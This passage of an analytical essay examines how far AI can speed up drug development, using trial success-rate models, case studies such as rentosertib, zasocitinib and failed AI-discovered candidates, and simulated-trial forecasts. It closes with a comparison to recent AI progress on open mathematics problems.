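| Drugs approved | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Both routes lead to 16 drugs, but the first requires twice as many trials in every phase, which is impossible if clinics are already full and budgets fully committed. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate still sends more candidates into Phase 3, where trials are the most expensive, so it does not quite halve the cost of each approval.

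Failures also add years when a disease has so few patients that researchers can test only one drug at a time. Suppose it takes three years to design a candidate, two for Phase 1, three each for Phases 2 and 3, and one for review. Most candidates fail early, so an attempt lasts about seven years on average. But if each attempt has an 8% chance of success, researchers need more than 12 attempts on average, or about 87 years.

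| Change | Average time to the first approved drug | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 years | 1 |
| Instantaneous design | 50 years | 1.7 |
| Phase 2 success doubled | 47 years | 1.9 |
| Both | 28 years | 3.1 |

The example assumes that researchers wait for one drug to fail before they design the next, which is the only reason instantaneous design looks almost as good as doubling the Phase 2 success rate. If they design the next drug during the trials, design adds almost no time to the total even without AI, so speeding it up gains very little. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would still bring a speedup of about 1.8.

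In an August 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of drug development. They found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, helped most, according to *AI in Drug R&D* by Shaywitz (2026), who co-wrote the article. Szalay had argued earlier, in an OECD chapter on AI and drug discovery, that reducing the failure rate by 20% at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the total cost of a project. In the earliest steps, however, saving money by running fewer experiments matters more than avoiding failures.

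The round numbers above give a similar result. Cutting failures by 20% multiplies approvals by 1.2 in Phase 1, 1.47 in Phase 2, 1.13 in Phase 3 and 1.02 at review. Making all four cuts doubles approvals. Phase 2 has the largest effect partly because it has the most failures to remove. A 20% cut there means rescuing or replacing 14 candidates in every 100, compared with two in every 100 at review. The comparison therefore shows where an improvement would be most valuable, but is little help in judging where one would be easiest to achieve.

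Bender and colleagues find that AI developers have mostly searched for molecules that bind to a target, because that is where the data is. Public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs have reached the market. But a drug must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, and help the patient without harming them. The results so far are consistent with this focus on binding. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports unusually high Phase 1 success for AI-discovered drugs but ordinary results in Phase 2.

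### Why better tools haven't made drugs cheaper

Earlier technologies made drug discovery faster without making it more productive, and AI could do the same. In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports a decline of about 80-fold over six decades. During the same period, chemists learned to make and screen compounds far more cheaply, and the cost of reading DNA collapsed.

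Whether the law still holds is less clear. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 article that Scannell co-wrote, argued that the decline had stopped around 2010, partly because companies had better information about their targets. More recently, according to The Century of Biology, he has presented figures that show the decline continuing. The answer depends on which years one looks at and how one counts spending. There is little sign of a strong recovery, though. US approvals stay at around 50 new drugs a year, while the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, or about $2.8 billion per new drug.

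Scannell and his colleagues proposed several causes in 2012. New drugs have to improve on a growing collection of old ones, many of them cheap and effective. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies also came to rely on screening huge numbers of compounds against a single protein, which may be a poor predictor of what happens in a patient.

Scannell and Jim Bosley developed the last point into a mathematical model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). It concerns predictive validity, or how well laboratory results, such as those from cells or mice, predict results in patients. They found that raising the correlation between the two by 0.1 could help as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many compounds.

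A simplified model shows why. Suppose candidates' true quality and laboratory scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ (rho). Researchers score N candidates and take the highest scorer into trials. Its true quality is on average ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The table gives this expected quality.

| Correlation | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
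|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |

Researchers who screen 1,000 candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.6 do as well as those who screen a million using a test with a correlation of 0.4. Screening more candidates raises the highest score only slowly, and with a poor test much of the increase is luck. AI that designs a million molecules overnight has the same limitation as earlier screening robots, unless somebody also improves the test.

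The model doesn't measure how good researchers' tests are. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that many people in the field would consider a difference of 0.1 in correlation too small to notice or impossible to measure. To estimate the correlation directly, researchers would need to know how well a large number of candidates worked in patients, including the ones they rejected.

One of their hypotheses is that a good laboratory model leads to good drugs, and that once a disease has good drugs, companies lose interest in both the disease and the model. The rat model that predicts osteoporosis drugs so well is an example. The remaining diseases would then disproportionately lack a good model. If this is right, the average success rate of the past overstates the chance of success for diseases that are still uncured.

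Animal studies of acute injuries suggest how weak some models are. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies in small rodents and found evidence that a fifth had progressed to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies with enough information to judge, three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question, and four were successes with caveats. Another 29, including statins, had approval for some other disease. Many of those were existing medicines that researchers had tried on a new problem, so they shouldn't count as successes for the rodent model.

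### What genetics can reveal beforehand

Human genetics offers the best evidence that knowledge available before a trial can prevent failures. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active, roughly as a drug that blocks the protein would, so researchers can learn from their health what blocking it for a lifetime might do. For example, people with an inactive copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein turned out to lower the risk of heart attacks.

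In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues matched past drug programs with genetic findings about the same target and disease. Programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase 1 to approval. The advantage was greater when researchers were confident which gene was responsible, and it appeared mainly in Phases 2 and 3, where most drugs fail for lack of benefit.

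Companies didn't assign genetic support at random, so some of the advantage may come from other features of well-understood diseases. Still, the pattern is consistent with target choice mattering. Only about 7% of the programs had such support, which suggests a lot of room for better choices. But if programs without it succeed 7% of the time, those with it succeed about 18% of the time, so more than four in five still fail.

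AI could help with some of the remaining work. A genetic signal often lies near several genes, and researchers must work out which one matters. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* uses Minikel's data to test methods for doing this, and it counts a past program as a failure if it ended without a launched drug. This allows a large test without new trials. However, a company may have ended a program for lack of money, and the test would then treat a good choice of gene as a bad one.

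Drugs backed by strong genetic evidence can also fail. People who inherit high levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, have more heart attacks. Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower those levels, but in September 2026 it announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial. A gene may act over a lifetime, while patients start a drug when their arteries are already diseased. It is not known whether this explains pelacarsen's failure.

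### Miniature organs and virtual cells

If tests in mice are poor predictors of how a drug will affect people, researchers can try human tissue instead. Organoids are small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells to resemble part of an organ. In an organ chip, fluid flows through tiny channels lined with human cells. In a 2022 study, the company Emulate tested its liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on patients were already known. The chip flagged 87% of the drugs that damage the liver and raised no false alarms, although the harmful drugs had generally looked acceptable in animal tests. The company was testing its own product on a small set of drugs, but the result suggests that tests on human cells can detect some harms that animal tests miss.

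Predicting whether a drug will help is harder than predicting whether it is toxic. A liver chip can detect poisoning because damaged cells release measurable substances within days. Depression and dementia involve many kinds of cells over years, and no one knows how neurons in a dish should respond if a dementia drug is working.

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as switching off a gene. Scientists train these models on measurements from individual cells, and the largest collections now cover hundreds of millions of cells. But Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, argues that these numbers are misleading because, as Shaywitz explains, the collections cover relatively few changes in relatively few kinds of cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs. Testing every pair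 in 400 types of cell would take 80 billion experiments, even without varying dose, timing or disease.

Koller thinks that AI has become good at making molecules for a given biological mechanism, but that researchers often choose the wrong mechanism. In her view, people don't understand human biology well enough for even a clever AI to deduce cures from what is already known, so more measurements have to come first. This challenges the idea that better reasoning could prevent most failures. The success of genetic support counts partly against her view, since companies could have used much of that evidence sooner. But the evidence came from measuring the DNA and health of very large numbers of people, which supports her point about data.

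She thinks researchers need only enough data to predict what matters for one disease, not a complete model of the cell. Collecting that data is a much smaller task, but researchers have to repeat it for the next disease.

### Simulated trials

Some companies now try to predict the results of whole trials. The Copenhagen start-up BioinvestGPT says it uses DNA sequences to simulate patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and then simulates the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare form of muscular dystrophy, would have an insignificant benefit. Novartis's chief executive expected the drug's sales to peak at $5 billion a year. The trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value.

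The start-up had sent Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success* (Beasley, 2026) reports that five of the first six were correct. Besides del-desiran, the start-up correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, a weak benefit for one heart drug, and failure for another. It wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen. Its co-founder Bragi Lovetrue later said that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of lipoprotein(a).

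Beasley also predicted in the article that litifilimab would fail two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks organs throughout the body. On 3 December, Biogen announced that both trials had missed their main goal. If the two identical trials count as one prediction, the record is now six out of seven.

Making the predictions in advance rules out the most common problem with such claims, which is that the answers were already in the training data. But with only seven predictions, someone tossing a coin would get at least six right about 6% of the time. If 20 start-ups had each made seven predictions this way, one of them would probably have a record this good, and journalists would write about that one. Four of the seven treatments failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right at least four times.

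It also matters which trials the company chose to predict. Biogen's Diana Gallagher told Beasley that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm relying on historical data could be prone to predicting failure. Failure was the correct prediction here, but also the obvious one. The company claims that more than 90% of its simulations are right, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026), which originated in a Swedish business newspaper. Outsiders can't check that figure without a full list of the predictions. The company has now given the Swedish newspaper ten more predictions, for trials at seven Nordic firms. It would take about 35 to distinguish a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time.

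Even moderately accurate forecasts could be very useful. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase 2 and 30 of them would pass. If a simulation correctly classified 80% of the good drugs and 80% of the bad ones, 24 good drugs and 14 bad ones would go on to testing. Companies would run 38 trials instead of 100, and the Phase 2 success rate would rise from 30% to 63%, slightly more than the doubling in the earlier example.

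But they would also discard six drugs that work. If the company stopped there, fewer patients would get a new treatment than before. To gain from the simulation, it would have to give the free trial places to other candidates. It would need about 263 candidates to fill all 100 places, and could then expect 63 successes instead of 30. So prediction makes fast molecule design more valuable. For a disease without any good candidates, the simulation would only show sooner that the existing ones don't work.

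Simulations can also improve trials instead of replacing them. GMJ News' *Multi-agent AI system accelerates clinical trial design using real-world patient data* (2026) describes EmulatRx, a system from Weill Cornell Medicine that tests and refines trial plans on real patient records. Better plans could help effective drugs that would otherwise fail because researchers enrolled the wrong patients or measured the wrong outcome.

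Drug companies remain cautious, and Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Beasley that AI was not close to making definitive predictions. BioinvestGPT predicts that Takeda's zasocitinib will fail in Phase 2 trials for two bowel diseases. The results are due before the end of 2026. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which also simulates trials, thinks human trials will always be necessary, but expects that within a few years it will seem unethical to enrol patients in a trial that will most likely fail.

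### Does a good predictor carry over to the next disease?

A drug's results in one disease may carry over poorly even to a closely related one, as happened with litifilimab. While the drug was failing in systemic lupus, Biogen also tested it in 455 patients with cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE Phase 3* (Campbell, 2026) reports that skin disease improved by at least 70% in significantly more patients on the drug than on placebo. The systemic lupus trials were larger, with 549 and 561 patients, but in them the drug did only slightly better than placebo.

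The two diseases share a name and at least part of a mechanism, and the drug acts on the same immune cells in both. Yet someone who learned from the skin trial that blocking those cells helps would have wrongly predicted success in the systemic trials. The endpoints also differed, so the drug may have had effects in systemic lupus that the trials were poorly suited to detect. Biogen noted that patients on placebo did better in the Phase 3 trials than in the Phase 2 study. Phase 2 had counted inflamed joints after 24 weeks, while Phase 3 used a broader index of the disease after a year. So even within systemic lupus, success in Phase 2 did not predict the Phase 3 result.

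Predictions about safety should carry over between diseases better than predictions about benefit, which depend more on the particular disease. Drugs for lupus and asthma both pass through the liver, so a model that recognises liver damage can serve both. Knowledge about absorption and many practical aspects of running a trial also carries over. Shaywitz contrasts protein folding, where evidence from other species helps a great deal, with neurodegenerative diseases, where it helps much less. Progress has often been slowest in diseases that are most specific to humans and hardest to measure in living patients.

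BioinvestGPT's record is a possible counterexample, because its correct predictions cover muscular dystrophy, cancer, heart disease, infection and lupus. If a method based on DNA works across such different conditions, researchers might not have to build a new predictor for every disease. But one or two results in each area are too few to show whether it works equally well in all of them. The error about pelacarsen came from a detail of one particle in the blood, and that kind of knowledge wouldn't help with the next disease.

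Developers also need results from patients to test a predictor. For common infections or high blood pressure, they can check it against many past trials of drugs that worked and drugs that didn't. Most rare diseases have no approved drug, so there may be no success to learn from, and for slow diseases each new result takes years. Predictions will therefore probably take longest to become reliable for rare and slow diseases, where each failed trial wastes the most time.

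## What has AI-driven drug discovery delivered so far?

Drug developers have used AI to find targets and design molecules for about ten years, and some of the resulting drugs have reached large trials. None has full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked on 18 November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, though whether AI discovered it depends on how "discovered" is defined. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027.

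### Which drugs count as AI-discovered?

Developers can use AI to find a target, design a molecule, predict how the molecule will behave in the body, or choose which disease to test it against. Nobody has set a rule for how many of these steps AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that the FDA's approval records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them.

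Counts of AI-discovered drugs therefore vary a lot. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis from a 2026 cancer conference that found 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies in human trials. The best-known study of success rates, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), counted 75 that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, even that count used a broad definition, which covered new molecules and vaccines, older drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had found.

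IQVIA includes only programs in which it could verify that AI played a part. In most of them, AI designed a molecule, usually against a target that researchers already knew. AI found the target in a smaller group, and it did both in only a handful.

Whether AI has delivered an approved drug depends on whether repurposed drugs count. In early 2020, the London company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19, and picked baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in COVID-19 that November and fully approved it for hospitalised adults in May 2022. AI shortened the search for a candidate, and nobody had to design or make a new molecule because baricitinib was already on sale. Doctors still had to test it in large trials with COVID-19 patients.

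Another borderline case is a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls it perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. The companies use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumor, and the treatment met its goals in a Phase 3 trial in 2026. Here AI makes a decision about each patient, which is different from discovering one drug for everyone.

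### Success rates

Jayatunga and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Boston Consulting Group, looked at how many AI-discovered drugs had passed each phase by the end of 2023. The table compares their results with IQVIA's more recent ones and with Norstella's figures for the whole industry.

| Group of drugs | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues: AI-discovered drugs | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
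| IQVIA: AI-enabled programs at small companies, latest three years | 75% | Similar to other small companies |
| Norstella: whole industry, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% |

The Phase 1 result is very unlikely to be luck. If each drug had only a 47% chance of passing, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 attempts would be less than one in 10,000. But ten drugs are too few to conclude much about Phase 2. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance, would produce at least four successes about 30% of the time. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

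*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* warns that the sample is also not random. Jayatunga and colleagues compiled it from the pipelines of more than 100 companies that specialise in AI, so they depended heavily on what those companies chose to report. A company is more likely to announce a successful trial than to explain why it dropped a drug.

IQVIA's comparison is better in this respect, because IQVIA checked the role of AI and compared small companies with other small companies. It still found a substantial advantage in Phase 1 and none in Phase 2. IQVIA describes its set of programs as relatively small. The two groups contain different drugs, so the 75% does not mean that AI has become worse since 2023.

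The difference between the phases has two main explanations. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests, while success in Phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues give AI less credit for the Phase 1 results, because most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whether or not AI designed the molecule.

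To decide between these explanations, we would need to compare AI-designed molecules with conventional ones aimed at the same targets. Many such comparisons should be possible, because companies often pursue the same targets. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs.

Even if the Phase 1 advantage is real, it saves less than it seems to. With the round numbers from the previous section, raising Phase 1 success from 50% to 88% increases a drug's chance of approval from 8% to 14%. Developers would need to start about seven drugs for each approval instead of twelve, but this would save only Phase 1 trials, which are the smallest and cheapest. They would run just as many Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials per approval as before, because the extra drugs that survive Phase 1 would fail later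 at the usual rate.

The calculation also assumes that AI-discovered drugs do as well in Phase 3 as other drugs. According to ProMarket, the Boston Consulting Group's analysis made the same assumption because the first AI-designed drugs were only just reaching that phase.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software analysed biological data from patients' tissue and picked out a protein called TNIK. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico then used a generative model to propose molecules that would block the protein.

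*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that going from the target to an optimised molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. This is roughly a threefold speedup for this stage relative to the industry norm, since nobody ran the same project without AI.

Human testing began in 2021. In the Phase 2a trial, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors at 21 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that patients tolerated the drug well, though liver problems and diarrhoea led some to stop taking it. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can push out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily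 dose and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

These averages are imprecise because each group had fewer than 20 patients. The 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals gives about a 7% chance of a difference this large if the drug did nothing. The trial also tested three dosing schedules, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. The results are a reasonable basis for a larger trial, but they don't establish that rentosertib works.

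Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in Phase 3, nearly two years after the company released the main Phase 2a results in November 2024. The new trial is due to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. Its main endpoint is how fast their lung capacity declines over the year. Trials of nintedanib, a fibrosis drug that the FDA approved in 2014, used the same endpoint over the same period, so AI has not shortened the time needed to follow patients.

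The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, about three years after the first dose. The last patient needs one year of treatment, so recruitment and analysis must take up most of the other two. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts if all goes well, which would mean 2030 at the latest.

In that case, rentosertib would have taken about nine years from first human dose to approval, or ten and a half including the 18 months of discovery. If discovery had taken four and a half years instead, the total would have been thirteen and a half. A threefold speedup in discovery therefore makes the whole project only about 1.3 times faster. Saving three years still matters a great deal to people with this disease, who often live only a few years after diagnosis.

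### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is further along, but the label fits it less well. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in the immune reactions that cause psoriasis. Researchers already knew the target, and deucravacitinib, another pill that blocks it, reached the market in 2022.

The biotech company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib with chemistry simulation software from Schrödinger. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly the atoms of a drug and a protein attract each other, with machine learning, which finds patterns in earlier results. Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion, describes the process as AI-assisted in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, and BioSpace calls the drug "designed with AI". But Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I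 would use" for a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020.

The resulting drug, zasocitinib, seems very good. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a third trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, according to the trial's principal investigator (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*).

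Stein Gold attributes the difference partly to how selectively the drug acts on TYK2, the property Nimbus was trying to improve. Takeda estimated from laboratory tests that a normal dose of zasocitinib blocks TYK2 by 91% over a day, compared with 24% for deucravacitinib. At higher doses, a less selective drug is more likely to block related proteins too. So a better-designed molecule can help patients more when the target is right. But it's hard to say how much the software contributed, because experienced chemists worked with it throughout.

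The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review, a faster process for drugs that may offer a significant improvement. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027. That would be about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, while IQVIA's median for clinical development alone is ten years. But any psoriasis drug would benefit from the fact that millions of people have the disease, doctors can see whether the skin is clearing, and the main results arrive after 16 weeks. The software helped chemists evaluate more designs before making them, but there is no sign that it shortened the trials.

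Zasocitinib also tests Amodei's idea that drugs with large effects need only small trials. If 70% of patients respond to a drug and 12% respond to placebo, about ten patients per group are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. But Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients, because even a drug with a large effect has to be checked for uncommon side effects and compared with other pills.

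GB-0895, the next late-stage candidate, is in much the same position. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise this severe asthma antibody to bind its target tightly and last longer in the body, so patients need an injection only every six months. Another company's antibody against the same target has been on sale since 2021. Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of its two Phase 3 trials. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028, so recruitment alone should take more than two years.

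Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI in clinical trials will be limited to tasks such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA. He says the bigger costs come from negotiating with hundreds of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data.

### Candidates that failed

Several AI-discovered drugs have already failed, or their developers have dropped them.

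| Candidate and disease | What AI did | Last stage | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Phase 1 | Did not meet the developers' criteria, despite good safety |
| EXS-21546, cancer | Helped design the molecule | Phase 1/2 | A rival's data suggested limited benefit |
| BEN-2293, atopic dermatitis | Helped choose the target | Phase 2a | No better than placebo for itch or inflammation |
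| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Phase 2 | Too little benefit |
| Ulotaront, schizophrenia | Analysed the behaviour of treated mice | Phase 3 | No significant advantage over placebo |

DSP-1181 is the clearest example of how little fast design can achieve alone. Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo said they found it in less than a year, compared with a typical four and a half years. In 2020 it became one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter human trials, but the companies dropped it after Phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cautions that companies abandon drugs for many reasons, including competition and strategy, so the molecule itself may not have been the problem.

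Exscientia's other candidate in the table, EXS-21546, blocked a protein called the A2A receptor to help the immune system attack tumors. The company stopped work after a competitor's results raised doubts about the approach, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. A better molecule could not have helped much if the target was wrong. But by stopping early, the company avoided paying for a larger trial of an idea that probably wouldn't work.

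The failures of BEN-2293 and REC-994 are harder to blame on old-fashioned target selection, because AI had helped choose the target or the match between compound and disease. Recursion found REC-994 by using AI to analyse images of cells. The drug was safe, and brain scans after a year showed signs of a possible benefit, but the improvement didn't last as patients continued treatment. AI shortened the search for a compound, but doctors still had to treat patients for at least a year before they could see whether it helped. Verge Genomics also used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

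Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, is a possible exception to the claim that AI-discovered drugs have no Phase 3 record. Its developers found it with a system that used machine learning to recognise how drugs change the behaviour of mice. It failed two Phase 3 trials in 2023, in which patients on placebo also improved a lot. MedCity News (2023) listed a schizophrenia drug among that year's disappointments for AI, along with drugs for atopic dermatitis and cancer. Many later lists leave ulotaront out, perhaps because AI didn't design the molecule. But if baricitinib counts as a success for AI, ulotaront should probably count as a failure.

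These examples can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people tend to write about the most prominent disappointments. Most new drugs fail, so even a method that doubled the success rate would produce many failures. In all of these cases, AI was used before the first human dose, and the trials then ran as usual.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

The companies above mostly used software built for chemistry or biology. Two newer systems, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, use general-purpose language models to do more of a scientist's thinking. Their developers first described them in 2025, and *Nature* published papers on both in 2026.

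A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language. Some of its AI agents then propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs and tries to improve the best ones.

In one project, an AI system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose which suggestions to test, and laboratory staff tried them on leukemia cells. Several drugs killed the cells or slowed their growth at doses that patients could plausibly take. One was KIRA6, a compound that researchers had not previously considered for this cancer. These results are an early step, though, because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish without helping patients.

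In another project, at Stanford University, Co-Scientist proposed three classes of drugs for liver scarring, all of which affect how cells switch genes on and off. Researchers tested them on organoids made from human liver cells, and two of the three classes reduced scarring. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of lymphoma. An organoid resembles a liver more closely than a single layer of cells does, but it has no immune system or blood supply, and tests on one can't show whether a patient would live longer.

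The most striking speed comparison comes from outside drug discovery. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before they published the answer, Co-Scientist suggested the same explanation in two days. But it could read their earlier papers, one of which contained an important part of the solution. The decade also included the experiments that showed the explanation was right, so it can't be compared directly with the two days Co-Scientist took to produce a hypothesis.

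Robin took on more of the research cycle. FutureHouse asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, which they do less well in people with the disease. It also suggested drugs and an experiment to test them. People ran the experiment on human retinal cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data. One of the drugs helped the cells clear debris. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, an eye drop for glaucoma that Japan approved in 2014.

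The project took about two and a half months from the initial idea to submitting a paper. AI sped up reading, choosing hypotheses, planning and analysis. Humans chose the disease, handled the cells, ran the instruments and wrote the detailed instructions that the data-analysis agent needed. FutureHouse didn't have a second team do the same project without Robin, so the size of the speedup is unknown. Scientists had also already studied drugs related to ripasudil in retinal cells, so the idea was less original than it might appear.

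Nobody knows yet whether ripasudil helps people with macular degeneration. In 2023, the FDA approved the first two drugs for the advanced form of the disease, based on trials that followed patients for one to two years. Robin wouldn't make such trials shorter. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of ripasudil and vorinostat, so they could probably skip some of the early tests a new molecule would need. But a company has less reason to pay for a large trial when others can sell the same drug cheaply, so somebody else may have to fund it.

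### How much can so young a record show?

The AI-discovered drugs now in late trials all came from AI that is old by today's standards. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 and Insilico had its molecule by 2021, both before ChatGPT existed. Even Co-Scientist and Robin first ran on models that are now several generations behind.

Clinical evidence about today's AI will take years to arrive. If a drug designed by a model in December 2026 entered human trials a year later, it would finish Phase 2 in late 2033, based on BIO's average durations. It would be approved in about 2037, based on IQVIA's ten-year median. A fast-acting drug for a common disease could be several years faster, as zasocitinib has been, but a drug for dementia might not be.

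Shaywitz borrows a comparison from Koller to explain why this delay matters for AI in particular. An AI that writes code can run it, learn within seconds whether it works, and try again. An AI that chooses drug targets may have to wait for a trial that takes years and costs millions before it learns whether it chose well. By then, its developers will have replaced it many times. They can train its successors on the result, but they will have few such results.

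Measuring an improvement will also take many drugs. Researchers would need results from roughly 115 AI-discovered drugs to distinguish a Phase 2 success rate of 40% from the industry's 28% with 80% power, and Jayatunga and colleagues had ten. About 22 would be enough if AI doubled the rate to 56%, so a large improvement could be detected much sooner. For a fair comparison, the AI-discovered drugs and the rest of the industry's would have to be for similar diseases and have similarly uncertain targets.

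Today's models may be much better than those of 2020 at judging which targets matter in a disease, but no trial so far could have detected such an improvement. Or they may be limited by the same lack of human data that Koller describes. The Phase 2 results of older drugs don't show which is true, and neither does the impressive performance of newer models in fields where answers are quick to check.

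Designing drugs with AI has not so far shortened the trials of any late-stage candidate.

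## How fast does AI progress where no physical experiment is needed?

Mathematicians have thousands of open problems, and many have no more in common than two unrelated diseases. But mathematicians don't need physical experiments to test a proof, and a computer can often check it. If variety alone were enough to slow research, AI should have made slow progress in mathematics too.

### Mathematics in 2026

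*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The pace rose from less than one solution a year to the equivalent of 64 a year, an increase of around 70 times. This increase is for the whole list, so it isn't directly comparable with the speedup of a single drug project.

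Two of the results show how different the problems were. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of several results that DeBardeleben lists as signs of the trend. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model showed that it can grow faster than that.

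In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

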